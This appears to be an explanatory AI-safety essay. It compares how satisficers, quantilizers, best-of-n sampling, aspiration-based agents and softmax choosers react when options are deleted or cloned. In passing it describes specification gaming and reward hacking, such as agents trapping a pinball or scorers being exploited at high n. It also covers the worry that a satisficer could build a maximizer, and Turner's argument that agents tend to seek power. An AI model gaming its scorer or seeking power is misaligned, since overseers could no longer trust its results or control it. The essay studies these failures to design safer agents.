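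Suppose the set of options is finite and the chooser's strict preferences between pairs don't run in a circle. Tyson shows that strong expansion then holds exactly when we can give the options distinct scores and describe the rule by a threshold that never falls as the menu shrinks, with one exception. The threshold may fall if none of the remaining options reaches it. A constant threshold with the best-available fallback fits this description. The slack rule doesn't, because its threshold fell from 4.8 to 4 while an option scoring 5 was still available.

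Tyson's assumption that larger menus blur comparisons is plausible for people who get overwhelmed by options, but an added option can also make a decision easier. Tyson reports Yossi Feinberg's example that choosing between death by firing squad and death by electrocution may be harder than choosing among those two and dinner at Buckingham Palace. Tyson replies that the example breaks his assumption only if the dinner makes the chooser notice a preference between the two executions. Experiments are needed to find out whether a longer menu blurs an AI system's comparisons.

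### Better than average

A professor uses the database agent's original test and accepts every student who scores at least the applicants' mean. Alice scores 5, Bob 4 and Charlie 0, so the mean is 3 and Alice and Bob pass. If Charlie withdraws, the mean rises to 4.5 and only Alice passes.

Bob's rejection violates alpha, and the rule also violates beta. If Dana, who scores 10, joins the original three applicants, the mean rises to 4.75. Alice still passes, but Bob no longer does.

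The size of these shifts follows from the definition of the mean. If n options have mean m, deleting an option with score s changes the mean to

m + (m − s) / (n − 1)

Charlie scored 3 below the mean in a group of three, so his withdrawal raised the mean by 3/2. The rule rejects only options that score below the mean, so deleting a rejected option always raises the threshold. The increase is larger when the deleted option scored further below the mean, and smaller when the menu is longer.

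Repeatedly deleting whatever the rule rejects turns it into argmax. The rule rejects Charlie first. Once Charlie is gone, it rejects Bob too, which leaves only Alice. The same thing happens on any finite menu, because the top scorer always passes and the deletions stop only when all the remaining scores are equal. This is awkward for a rule meant to restrain an agent, because an overseer who removes the actions the agent has already rejected also removes the poor options that kept the standard low.

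"Average" is ambiguous when several options lead to the same outcome. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) describes two versions of an agent who wants an outcome close to the average. One version averages over the distinct outcomes, and the other averages over all the options, counting an outcome once for each option that leads to it. For the professor, adding a fourth student with a score of 0 leaves the first average at 3 but lowers the second to 2.25. Under the second version, extra copies of a bad option therefore make the standard easier to meet.

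### Group averages in training

A comparison with the mean is also part of *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method for language models that DeepSeek introduced in its 2024 paper *DeepSeekMath*. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and a reward function scores each one. Training makes a response more likely if it beats the group's mean and less likely if it falls short. The strength of the push depends on

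(score − group mean) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

If three responses score 5, 4 and 0, their training signals are about +0.93, +0.46 and −1.39. Without the response that scored 0, the other two get +1 and −1. Training therefore encourages the response that scored 4 when the group includes the one that scored 0, and discourages it otherwise.

This affects what the model learns, but it doesn't mean that the trained model compares options with their average, since it doesn't compute a group mean when it writes a response. GRPO also doesn't train the model to settle for above-average responses. The groups are random samples of the model's own output, so if the signal is simply the score minus the mean, random differences between groups average out and training pushes the model's expected reward up. As the model improves, the mean rises, so a response that earned a positive signal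 early in training can earn a negative one later.

Two modifications from 2025 change how the makeup of a group affects training. Liu and colleagues, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, drop the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to prompts on which the scores hardly differ. In the example, the signal for the response that scored 4 would then go from +1 to −0.5. DAPO, a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups in which every response is right or every response is wrong, since no response in them differs from the mean. If engineers instead removed the worst response from every group before computing the mean, middling responses would be compared with a higher mean each time, and averaging over many groups would not cancel that out.

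### Minimizing regret

Some rules compare an option with the rest of the menu separately in each possible state of the world. *Minimax regret* is a rule for agents that can't put probabilities on the states. An option's regret in a state is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Largest regret without c | Largest regret with c |
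|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| b | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| c | −10 | 9 | – | 15 |

The rule picks a when the menu is a and b, but picks b when c is added. The rule never picks c, which is a terrible choice in state 1, but c raises the best payoff in state 2 from 4 to 9. That adds 5 to the regret of both a and b in state 2. The largest regret for a rises from 4 to 9, while b's stays at 5 because b previously had no regret in state 2.

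Removing c makes the agent switch from b to a, so alpha fails. Beta would also fail if b's payoff in state 2 were 5 instead of 4. Then a and b would tie without c, but the agent would pick only b with c on the menu.

Regret is menu-dependent because the agent measures it against the options it has. If the designer instead fixes a benchmark payoff for each state in advance, each option's largest regret is the same on every menu, and the rule becomes argmax again. The agent must then be able to say what a good result in each state would have been, including results it has no permitted way to reach. *Maximin*, which picks the option with the best worst-case payoff, avoids menu dependence without a benchmark. It ties a with b at a worst payoff of 0, whether or not c is available.

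### Aiming for a target

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues design agents that plan to meet an *aspiration* set by the designer, instead of maximizing anything. In the simplest version, which *Aspiration-Based Designs 2* describes, the aspiration is a target number for the expected total of some quantity. The agent picks one candidate action that is expected to fall short of the target and one that is expected to overshoot it, then chooses between them at random, with odds that make the expected total equal the target.

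Suppose three actions yield 0, 3 and 6 apples and the target is 4. Only the 6 overshoots, so it must be one of the agent's two candidates. The design leaves open how the agent selects its candidates, so suppose it picks the other by tossing a coin between the 0 and the 3. To average 4 apples, it must take the 6 a third of the time if the other candidate is the 3, and two thirds of the time if it is the 0.

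| | 0 apples | 3 apples | 6 apples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three available | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 0 forbidden | – | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4 |
| 3 forbidden | 1/3 | – | 2/3 | 4 |

The target is absolute and stays at 4, but the agent still breaks Luce's rule. With all three actions available, it chooses the 6 one and a half times as often as the 3. Once the 0 is forbidden, it chooses the 6 only half as often as the 3. As with SITAlign's threshold, the odds between the remaining options have to change when an option is removed, because the average is held fixed.

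Forbidding the worst action makes this agent *less* likely to take the highest-scoring one, the opposite of its effect under the better-than-average rule. Forbidding the moderate action is more worrying, because only the extremes are left to balance each other. *Aspiration-Based Designs 2* gives the example of an agent that has to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature and could meet this target on average by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The design is meant to prevent this by using intermediate actions, which works only if the menu has some.

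The agent is guaranteed to meet its target only if the target lies between the lowest and highest expected totals it can achieve. If the only actions left bring 0 and 3 apples, it cannot meet a target of 4.

When a task has several steps, the agent chooses an action and then works out where its target lies between the lowest and highest totals that the action could lead to. In whatever state it reaches, it aims for the same relative position in the new range of possible totals. For example, if the target was a quarter of the way up the old range, the next target is a quarter of the way up the new one.

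A restriction in one place can therefore change what the agent does in another. Suppose a bus takes the agent to one of two markets with equal probability, it can buy up to 6 apples at either, and its target is 3. The expected total can be anything from 0 to 6, so the target is halfway up the range, and the agent aims for an average of 3 apples at each market. Now the southern market limits customers to 2 apples. The highest possible expected total falls to 4, which puts the target three quarters of the way up the range. The agent now aims for three quarters of the limit at each market, an average of 1.5 apples in the south and 4.5 in the north. The northern market's menu has not changed, but the agent buys more there to make up for the limit in the south.

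Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the method to several quantities at once and to ranges of acceptable values. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most a euro each. With one quantity and a range from some number up to the highest achievable total, the agent starts out as a satisficer. It may not remain one, because it shifts and shrinks its range as it goes, and the top of the range may later lie below the highest total it could still reach. Maximizing would then overshoot the range, so the agent avoids maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

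Other designs tie the target directly to the best available action. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets* (2024), the designer sets one overall target, and the agent derives a separate target for each state. As long as the agent's actual results meet the overall target, its target in a state equals the estimated value of the best action there. If that action is removed, the state's target drops to the estimated value of the next best action, even though the overall target hasn't changed.

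### Targets that adapt to what is on offer

The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a theory of *aspiration adaptation* for people with several goals that they can't combine into one score. Hegelich and colleagues state it formally and build Bartleby on it. The chooser has a target level for each goal. If no option meets all the targets, the chooser lowers one designated target by a step and tries again. If some option meets them all, the chooser raises the most urgent target that can go up without ruling out every option. When no target can go up, the chooser takes an option that meets them all.

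From a given starting point, this rule meets Arrow's choice condition, even though its targets move with the menu. Each step depends on whether at least one option meets a particular set of targets. If removing an option would change a step, that option must be the only one that meets those targets. The targets only rise from then on, so the chooser ends up taking that option and no other. Deleting an option that the chooser doesn't take therefore changes nothing.

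The targets carry over to the next occasion, so an option the chooser takes can affect its later choices. Suppose an agent rates actions from 0 to 4 on speed and on safety, and starts with a target of 2 for each. It raises its safety target first when it can raise targets, and lowers its speed target first when no option meets them. On Tuesday it must choose between y, with speed 1 and safety 4, and z, with speed 3 and safety 3. If its targets are still 2 and 2, it takes z, because y is too slow. But suppose it was offered an action with speed 2 and safety 4 on Monday. It would have taken that action and raised its safety target to 4. On Tuesday neither y nor z would meet the new targets, so the agent would lower its speed target to 1 and take y.

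Selten's theory sets no limit on how far the targets can fall, so if every option is destructive, they drop until one of the options passes. Hegelich and colleagues added Bartleby's fixed floors for this reason. They also cite a 2009 study by Rosenfeld and Kraus of 98 programs that computer science students wrote to solve two optimization problems. None of the programs computed the exact optimum, and judges found that about three quarters of them followed Selten's pattern of urgent goals, good-enough stopping points and retreat to lower targets. Programmers evidently write such rules unintentionally, so a designer may have to check for moving targets even in code that nobody described as a satisficer.

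## Quantilizers and the distribution they start from

A quantilizer picks from the top fraction q of its base distribution. Deleting actions changes that distribution, so the quantilizer may act differently even if it would never have taken the deleted actions.

### The top fraction of a base distribution

The exact definition used here is the one given by Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution. Rank the actions from highest score to lowest, with ties in any order, and go down the list adding up base probabilities until the total reaches q. The action that brings the total to q is the cutoff action. The quantilizer picks action a with probability

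Q(a) = D(a) / q, if a ranks above the cutoff action

Q(a) = the probability left over, if a is the cutoff action

Q(a) = 0, if a ranks below the cutoff action

With ten equally likely actions and q = 0.2, the agent takes each of the top two half the time. With q = 0.25, the cutoff falls halfway through the third action's probability, so the agent takes each of the top two with probability 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 and the third with probability 0.2.

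When q is 1, the agent samples from the base distribution unchanged, so an agent whose base is human behaviour imitates people. As q approaches zero, the agent's choice approaches the highest-scoring action with nonzero probability in the base distribution.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Actions above the cutoff become exactly 1/q times as likely. The cutoff action becomes at most 1/q times as likely, because the base probabilities of that action and those above it add up to at least q.

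### What the cap guarantees

Suppose each action has a hidden cost c(a), some harm that the score leaves out, and that this cost is never negative. The cap on probabilities then gives a cap on expected cost:

expected cost under Q = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·c(a) = (expected cost under D) / q

Taylor's guarantee, in the figures that MIRI quotes, is that a 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times as much harm on average as its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. If the people it imitates do something disastrous once in a million decisions, the 0.01-quantilizer does it at most once in ten thousand. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are disastrous, but does need a base distribution in which they are rare.

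The guarantee fails if actions can have hidden benefits. Take two equally likely actions, one with a low score and a hidden benefit of 100, the other with a high score and a hidden cost of 100. The base's average hidden cost is zero, but a 0.5-quantilizer always takes the second action and pays 100. Carey extends the guarantee to cover this. If the base's average hidden cost is at most k and no action has a hidden benefit above b, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most

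k/q + b(1 − q)/q

With k = 0, b = 100 and q = 0.5, the bound is exactly 100.

Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal in the sense that no other rule with the same worst-case expected harm has a higher expected score. The result assumes that hidden harm is never negative and that the designer knows only its average under the base, k. For any other rule, let 1/q be the largest factor by which it makes some action more likely than the base does. That action might cause all of the harm, in which case the rule's expected harm would be k/q, the same as the worst case for a q-quantilizer. The q-quantilizer scores at least as well because it gives the top-scoring actions as much probability as the factor of 1/q allows. If a rule can take an action that the base never takes, its expected harm has no upper limit.

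This result counts against a common way of combining imitation with optimization, picking the single action with the best weighted sum of score and human-likeness. If that action has a one-in-a-thousand probability under the base distribution, picking it every time makes it a thousand times as likely.

Quantilizing is optimal only if hidden losses have no known upper limit. If those losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, Carey shows that the best guarantee comes from maximizing the score or imitating the base distribution, never from anything in between. If neither is limited, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

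The guarantee weakens when a quantilizer makes a sequence of decisions. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses afresh at each of five steps can make one sequence of actions 10⁵ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The tenfold bound still holds if the total harm is the sum of the costs of each step, but not if the harm depends on the sequence as a whole. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to decisions with many steps and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the resulting policy, so planning this way is not much harder than ordinary optimization.

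### Deleting poor actions makes a quantilizer greedier

In the earlier example of ten equally likely actions with q = 0.2, suppose that after a deletion the agent rescales the remaining base probabilities to add up to 1.

| | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten available | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Five worst deleted | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best deleted | – | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Removing the five worst actions raises each remaining action's base probability to 0.2, so the best action fills the whole quota. The second-best action could be picked from the full menu but now cannot, which violates alpha. Removing the best action instead raises the base probability of each of the nine remaining actions to 1/9. The second-best action then fills 0.111 of the 0.2 quota, and the third-best fills the rest. Both can now be picked, but only the second-best could be picked from the full menu, which violates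 beta. Luce's rule fails in both cases.

Carey does not state a general rule for deletions, but one follows from the definition. Suppose the deleted actions all rank below the cutoff and have total base probability m. Rescaling divides the base probability of every survivor by 1 − m, so the top q of the new distribution is made up of actions that had only q(1 − m) in the old one. An action above the new cutoff gets probability

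(D(a) / (1 − m)) / q = D(a) / (q(1 − m))

The agent is now a q(1 − m)-quantilizer of the original base. For example, deleting half the base (m = 0.5) turns a 0.2-quantilizer into a 0.1-quantilizer. If an overseer deletes everything the agent would have rejected, m is 1 − q and the agent becomes a q²-quantilizer. Each repetition brings the agent closer to maximizing, much as it did for the better-than-average rule.

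Measured against the original base, the cap has loosened from 1/q to 1/(q(1 − m)). The new base may be safer than the old one, though. Let C be the average hidden cost under the original base and K the average among the deleted actions. The survivors' average is

C′ = (C − mK) / (1 − m)

and the bound on the agent's expected cost goes from C/q to C′/q. It tightens only if K is greater than C, meaning that the deleted actions were costlier on average than the base as a whole.

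An agent can behave worse even when the bound on its expected cost gets tighter. Suppose the best of the ten actions has a hidden cost of 10, the five worst cost 4 each, and the others cost nothing. The base's average cost is 3, so the bound is 15, and the agent's actual expected cost is 5. Deleting the five worst actions lowers the base's average to 2 and the bound to 10. But the agent now takes the best action every time instead of half the time, so its expected cost doubles to 10. The deleted actions were all harmful, but the agent would never have taken them, so deleting them prevented no harm.

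The designer can undo this by resetting q to q/(1 − m). In the example, q becomes 0.4, and the top 40% of the five remaining actions is the original top two, each chosen with probability 1/2. Filtering has the same effect without changing q, because the agent ranks the full menu and never picks the forbidden actions anyway.

The choice between masking and filtering is less clear when the forbidden actions are at the top. If the best action is forbidden, filtering by redrawing until the pick is permitted would make the agent take the second-best action every time, ten times as often as the base does. Masking spreads the probability over the second- and third-best actions, and neither is more than 5.6 times as likely as under the original base.

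Rescaling also assumes that the base distribution obeys Luce's rule. If the base describes how a trusted engineer acts, blocking one action might lead her to take a similar one, rather than make all her other actions proportionally more likely. A base re-estimated for the smaller menu could therefore differ from a rescaled one.

### Early tests in simulated worlds

Resetting q after each deletion below the cutoff amounts to keeping the cutoff score fixed. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied such an agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. It explores until it has seen every state of its world, then picks uniformly at random among the states whose observed reward reaches a threshold, and stays in the one it picked. Deleting other states never changes the odds between two that reach the threshold, so this version satisfies Luce's rule as long as at least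 one state reaches it. However, the 1/q cap is no longer fixed, because the choice becomes more concentrated when fewer states reach the threshold.

The agent draws from states rather than plans, because most of the plans it would draw from could lead to the same faulty state. Everitt and colleagues proved that if at most one state in a thousand has a faulty reward, a well-chosen threshold keeps the agent within about 0.06 of the best possible average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof assumes that the agent can reach any state and remain there, and that states with high rewards are common.

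The paper also includes an experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and one, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each. With four goal tiles, an agent trained by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, earned an average true reward of about 0.01 because it spent almost all its time on the faulty tile. A softmax version earned 0.11, and the quantilizing agents earned between 0.67 and 0.77. With only one goal tile, the quantilizing agents averaged between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on the threshold. Their results also varied widely between runs, as expected when an agent draws one tile at random and stays on it.

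Carey's 2019 experiments used human demonstrations and harder tasks. In each of the three environments, the agent received a score that only partly captured what the designer wanted.

| Environment | Score the agent saw | What the designer wanted | What the maximizer did | Human recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 |
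| Hopper | Forward lean at the ankle | Stay up and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Points | Points without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Carey built the quantilizers by ranking the recordings by score and training a neural network to imitate only the top fraction q. An imitator learned from all the recordings, and a reinforcement learning agent maximized the score. The methods description lists values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

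The quantilizers beat the maximizer on true performance in all three environments. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than the imitator, but quantilizers with larger q barely beat the imitator. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore more favourable than the detailed results.

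Quantilization also worked best in Hopper, although the theory suggests it should have worked best in Video Pinball, the only task that satisfied the assumption that hidden costs are never negative. Carey points out that a network trained on a limited set of recordings only approximates a true quantilizer. A small q makes the approximation worse, since the top 1% of 380 recordings is only about four recordings. The experiments are good evidence that maximizing these scores was a mistake, but weak evidence that quantilizing is better than copying people.

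### Best-of-n sampling

Developers of language models often use a simpler procedure called *best-of-n sampling*. They draw n candidate answers from a model, score each with a second model that estimates quality, and return the one with the highest score. The first model serves as the base distribution, and a larger n makes the procedure optimize harder. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-n sampling as an easy substitute that is almost as good as a quantilizer. However, a commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

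*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the exact factor by which best-of-n makes an answer more or less likely than the base does. If F is the share of the base that scores no higher than the answer, and ties are negligible, the factor is

n × F^(n−1)

Best-of-10 makes the very best answer 10 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, an answer at the 90th percentile 3.9 times as likely, and the median answer about a fiftieth as likely. A 0.1-quantilizer makes everything in the top tenth 10 times as likely and rules out the rest. Because best-of-n never makes an answer more than n times as likely, its expected hidden harm is at most n times the base distribution's, the same guarantee that a quantilizer with q = 1/n has. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's pick outscores 95% of the base distribution's answers on average, compared with 91% for best-of-10.

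Best-of-n is menu-dependent too. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives a formula for the probability of each answer, which for the ten equally likely actions gives these results:

| | Best | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 draws, all ten available | 41.0% | 26.3% | 16.0% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| 5 draws, five worst deleted | 67.2% | 25.0% | 6.8% | 1.0% | 0.03% | – |
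| 10 draws, all ten available | 65.1% | 24.1% | 7.9% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 5 draws, best deleted | – | 44.5% | 27.0% | 15.3% | 7.9% | 5.3% |

Deleting the worst half of the base has nearly the same effect as doubling n. But deleting the best action leaves the odds between the others unchanged, so the second-best is still 1.65 times as likely as the third. An action is chosen when it is drawn at least once and nothing better is drawn, and removing actions from the top multiplies this probability by the same factor for every remaining action. Best-of-n therefore satisfies Luce's rule when actions are deleted from the top of the ranking, but not when they are deleted from the bottom.

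The effect on n matters because scorers make mistakes, and drawing more candidates makes it more likely that one scores far above its real quality. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a common pattern in which performance rises with n and then falls. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly general conditions, average true quality either keeps moving in one direction as n grows or reverses exactly once. Their algorithm searches for the turning point using a sample of answers with both estimated and true scores. A system tuned to that point could go past it if someone later deleted low-scoring answers from its base distribution, since that acts like an increase in n.

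A flawed scorer doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a scorer that overrates every answer by the same amount. The ranking is still correct, so drawing more candidates does no harm. Best-of-n goes wrong when the errors favour some answers over others.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose a variant of best-of-N that draws N candidates and picks at random from the top N/M, rounded up. As N grows, this approaches a quantilizer with q = 1/M, so extra draws make the approximation more accurate without strengthening the optimization. Sriraman and Block derive the rule by maximizing the estimated score minus a penalty for making answers more than M times as likely as the base distribution does, which is another way to derive Taylor's optimality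 result.

They measure quality by how often an answer beats one drawn from the base. For ordinary best-of-N, the part of their error bound that comes from the scorer's mistakes grows with N. For the variant, that part depends on M, so more draws cannot increase it. But they prove that ordinary best-of-N does about as well as any method can when N is well tuned, and they expect it to remain the usual choice where developers don't need performance to keep improving with more draws. The advantage of quantilizing here is that it protects against setting N too high.

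*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested softmax sampling, another way of selecting less aggressively, in a robot experiment. The robot's control system generated 75 candidate actions, and a verifier scored them using a model of how the robot would respond. When that model underestimated the robot's response, taking the top-scoring action led to safe completion of 48.7% of tasks, compared with 43.8% without selection. Softmax sampling with a strong preference for high scores raised safe completion to 53.0% and cut safety violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. A much weaker preference lost most of the gain. The improvement was smaller when the errors were random noise, and no single setting was best throughout. Softmax sampling differs from quantilization, but the result supports the idea that not always taking the top-scoring option can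 help when the scorer is wrong.

A designer can also apply softmax to a whole base distribution D by giving each action the weight D(a) × e^(βs(a)), where β controls how much the score counts. These weights don't depend on the menu, so deleting other actions never changes the odds between two that remain. But the designer gives up a cap, fixed in advance, on how far an action's probability can rise above its base probability. An action with a rare and enormous score can take nearly all the probability, and hidden errors in the score can produce such an action.

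### The option of building a maximizer

One objection to satisficers is that they might build a maximizer if someone adds that option to the menu or the agent discovers it. Suppose the database agent accepts anything with a score of at least 60, and one of its possible actions is to write and run a program that maximizes speed by any means. That action will probably score well above 60, and the rule treats all acceptable actions alike, so the agent may take it. Arrow's choice condition doesn't prevent this, because the agent takes the new option.

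Taylor replied that a quantilizer rarely takes actions that are rare in its base distribution. MIRI says that maximizing is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. The cap means that a 0.01-quantilizer can make an action at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, however high the action scores. If the base distribution would lead to building a maximizer once in a million decisions, the quantilizer would build one at most once in ten thousand.

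How reassuring this is depends on the base distribution and on how often the agent acts. Over ten thousand independent decisions, a one-in-ten-thousand chance each time becomes about a 63% chance of the action happening at least once. Programmers often write optimization routines, so a base distribution drawn from their work might give delegating to an optimizer much more than a one-in-a-million chance. The reply works for actions that trusted people almost never take, and a designer would have to check that building a powerful maximizer is one of them.

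Another objection is that a quantilizer is equivalent to a maximizer with a limited output. In a long, fixed list of random draws from the base distribution, about one draw in 1,024 will be in the top 1/1,024 by score. A maximizer that can send only a number of about ten bits, used to select a place on the list, can therefore usually pick an action as good as that of a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024. Conversely, if short messages make up a large enough share of the base distribution, a quantilizer with a similarly small q scores about as well as a maximizer limited to short messages. On this view, anyone who thinks a superintelligent maximizer would be dangerous even with a very narrow output channel should be just as worried about a quantilizer.

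The comparison is sound for scores, but the risk depends on what the bits select. A maximizer that can only choose among 1,024 plans drawn from a careful engineer is doing best-of-1,024 sampling, and the list is unlikely to include a plan the engineer would almost never produce. That protection is missing if the maximizer uses its ten bits to start a short program instead. The objection is therefore strong against a base distribution spread over all short programs, where dangerous ones may be common, and much weaker against one that closely matches a trusted person.

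Bits also give a simple measure of a deletion's effect. A q-quantilizer uses log₂(1/q) bits of selection, about 2.3 when q is 0.2. Deleting half of the base from below the cutoff adds one bit relative to the original base. If q is at most 0.01, an overseer could delete 99% of the base without removing any action the agent might have taken, and this would add between six and seven bits.

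## Rules that favour whatever comes in many versions

Suppose a softmax agent has two actions with equal scores, one safe and one unsafe, and takes each half the time. If someone adds eight copies of the unsafe action, all ten actions have the same weight, and the agent does the unsafe thing nine times in ten. Luce's rule still holds, because the safe action is as likely as any single version of the unsafe one. The rule fixes the odds between individual options but doesn't limit the total probability of a group of similar options.

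A copy or near copy of an option already on the menu is a *clone*. Under softmax with temperature T, k versions of an action with score s have the same combined weight as a single action with score

s + T × ln k

If the database agent with T = 25 can purge the old records in nine slightly different ways, each scoring 20, together they count like one action scoring about 75, and the chance of a purge rises from 4.0% to 27.4%. The bonus grows slowly with the number of versions, but an agent that acts by writing text or code may have a million ways to carry out one plan, which would add 345 points. Argmax gives no such bonus, because a copy of a losing action also loses. Under argmax, copies matter only when actions tie for first place and the agent breaks the tie at random.

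### Red buses and blue buses

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this problem in 1960, in a review of the book that set out Luce's rule. His example used recordings of classical music, and the economist Daniel McFadden later made a version with buses famous. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The bus company then adds a blue bus with the same route and timetable, and the commuter doesn't care about colour. Under Luce's rule, the car and the two buses each get a third of the trips, so adding a bus that differs only in colour reduces car use. It would make more sense for the car to keep its half and each bus to get a quarter.

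Adjusting the weights can't fix this. For the car to keep its probability of one half when the blue bus arrives, the odds of the car against the red bus have to rise from 1:1 to 2:1, but Luce's rule keeps those odds fixed. If the blue bus then breaks down and the commuter masks it, choosing afresh from the car and the red bus, the car's probability is one half. If the commuter instead redraws from all three until the choice isn't the blue bus, the car's probability is two thirds. So a designer who wants a random chooser to ignore clones in this way has to give up the agreement between masking and redrawing.

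*Elimination by aspects*, a rule the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, handles the buses better. The chooser picks a feature at random, with probability proportional to its weight, discards every option without that feature, and repeats until one option is left. Suppose "car" and "bus" each have weight 1, and "red" and "blue" each have weight 0.1. Offered the car and the red bus, the commuter drives with probability 1/2.1, or 47.6%. Adding the blue bus lowers this only to 1/2.2, or 45.5%, because both buses get most of their weight from the same feature. Under Luce's rule, with weights of 1 for the car and 1.1 for each bus, it would fall to 31.3%. If the options share no features, the two rules give the same probabilities.

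*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) credits Tideman's 1987 work with a condition from voting theory called *independence of clones*. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes the winner, except perhaps from one clone to another. The Borda count fails this condition in the five-voter election described earlier. Every voter ranked C directly below B, so B and C were clones, and B won only because C was running.

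Depending on the rule, clones can also hurt each other's chances. Suppose 60% of voters prefer one kind of candidate and 40% another, and each voter names a single favourite. If two candidates of the popular kind run against one of the other kind, they may get 30% each and lose to the candidate with 40%.

### When copies help under satisficers and quantilizers

A satisficer that picks at random among the options reaching its threshold is as vulnerable to duplicates as softmax. If the safe action and nine versions of an unsafe action all reach the threshold, it takes the unsafe action nine times in ten. A satisficer that takes the first acceptable option on a list isn't affected by copies further down. But if the list is in random order, an unsafe version will come before the safe action nine times in ten.

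For a quantilizer, it depends on what the copies do to the base distribution. In the earlier example with ten equally likely actions and q = 0.2, suppose the top two, which the quantilizer takes half the time each, have the same score, and that one is safe and the other unsafe. Now add eight copies of the unsafe action:

- If each copy gets as much base probability as every other action, there are 18 equally likely actions, and ten of them tie for the top score. The top fifth of the distribution lies entirely within those ten. If the agent breaks ties at random, it does the unsafe thing nine times in ten.
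- If the nine unsafe versions divide the original 10% between them, the top fifth still consists of 10% safe and 10% unsafe actions, and the agent still takes the safe action half the time.

If the base distribution describes a trusted engineer, adding versions of a command should not raise their total probability. An engineer who purges records once in ten tasks won't purge them more often because there are nine ways to write the command. But if the base distribution gives equal probability to every command the agent could type, each added version makes purging more likely. The cap of 1/q then offers little protection, because the base probability of purging has itself risen from one tenth to one half.

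### Why the larger set of outcomes attracts more goals

The number of options can matter even when they are not copies of each other. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) compare two sets of outcomes and ask how many of an agent's possible goals would lead it to the larger set. Their simplest example is a version of the video game Pac-Man with three outcomes. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he survives to reach either a cherry or an apple. The argument has four steps.

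1. Hold the agent's way of deciding fixed, and treat its goal as an input that someone could change. Here the goal is a utility function that gives the three outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

2. Collect every goal that results from shuffling those values among the outcomes. This collection is the *orbit* of the utility function, and with three different values it has six members.

3. Check whether the agent is *retargetable* from the ghost to the fruit. Take any goal that makes the ghost more likely than the fruit. Swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's must give a goal that makes the fruit more likely, and so must swapping it with the apple's. No two of these swaps, from whatever ghost-favouring goals they start, may lead to the same new goal.

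4. Count. Each goal that favours the ghost has two partners of its own that favour the fruit. In every orbit, at least twice as many goals therefore favour the fruit as favour the ghost.

The table shows the chance that each of four kinds of agent ends up with fruit. The softmax agent has a temperature of 1, the satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3, and the quantilizer has q = 1/2 and a uniform base distribution.

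| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximizer | Softmax | Satisficer | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 0.7% | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 0.7% | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 99.3% | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 99.3% | 50% | 67% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under four of the six goals, the maximizer, the softmax agent and the quantilizer are more likely to get fruit than to meet the ghost. The satisficer favours the fruit under only two goals and is equally likely to get either outcome under the other four, although Turner and Tadepalli describe it in the same way as the other three. The satisficer still satisfies the theorem, because it never favours the ghost.

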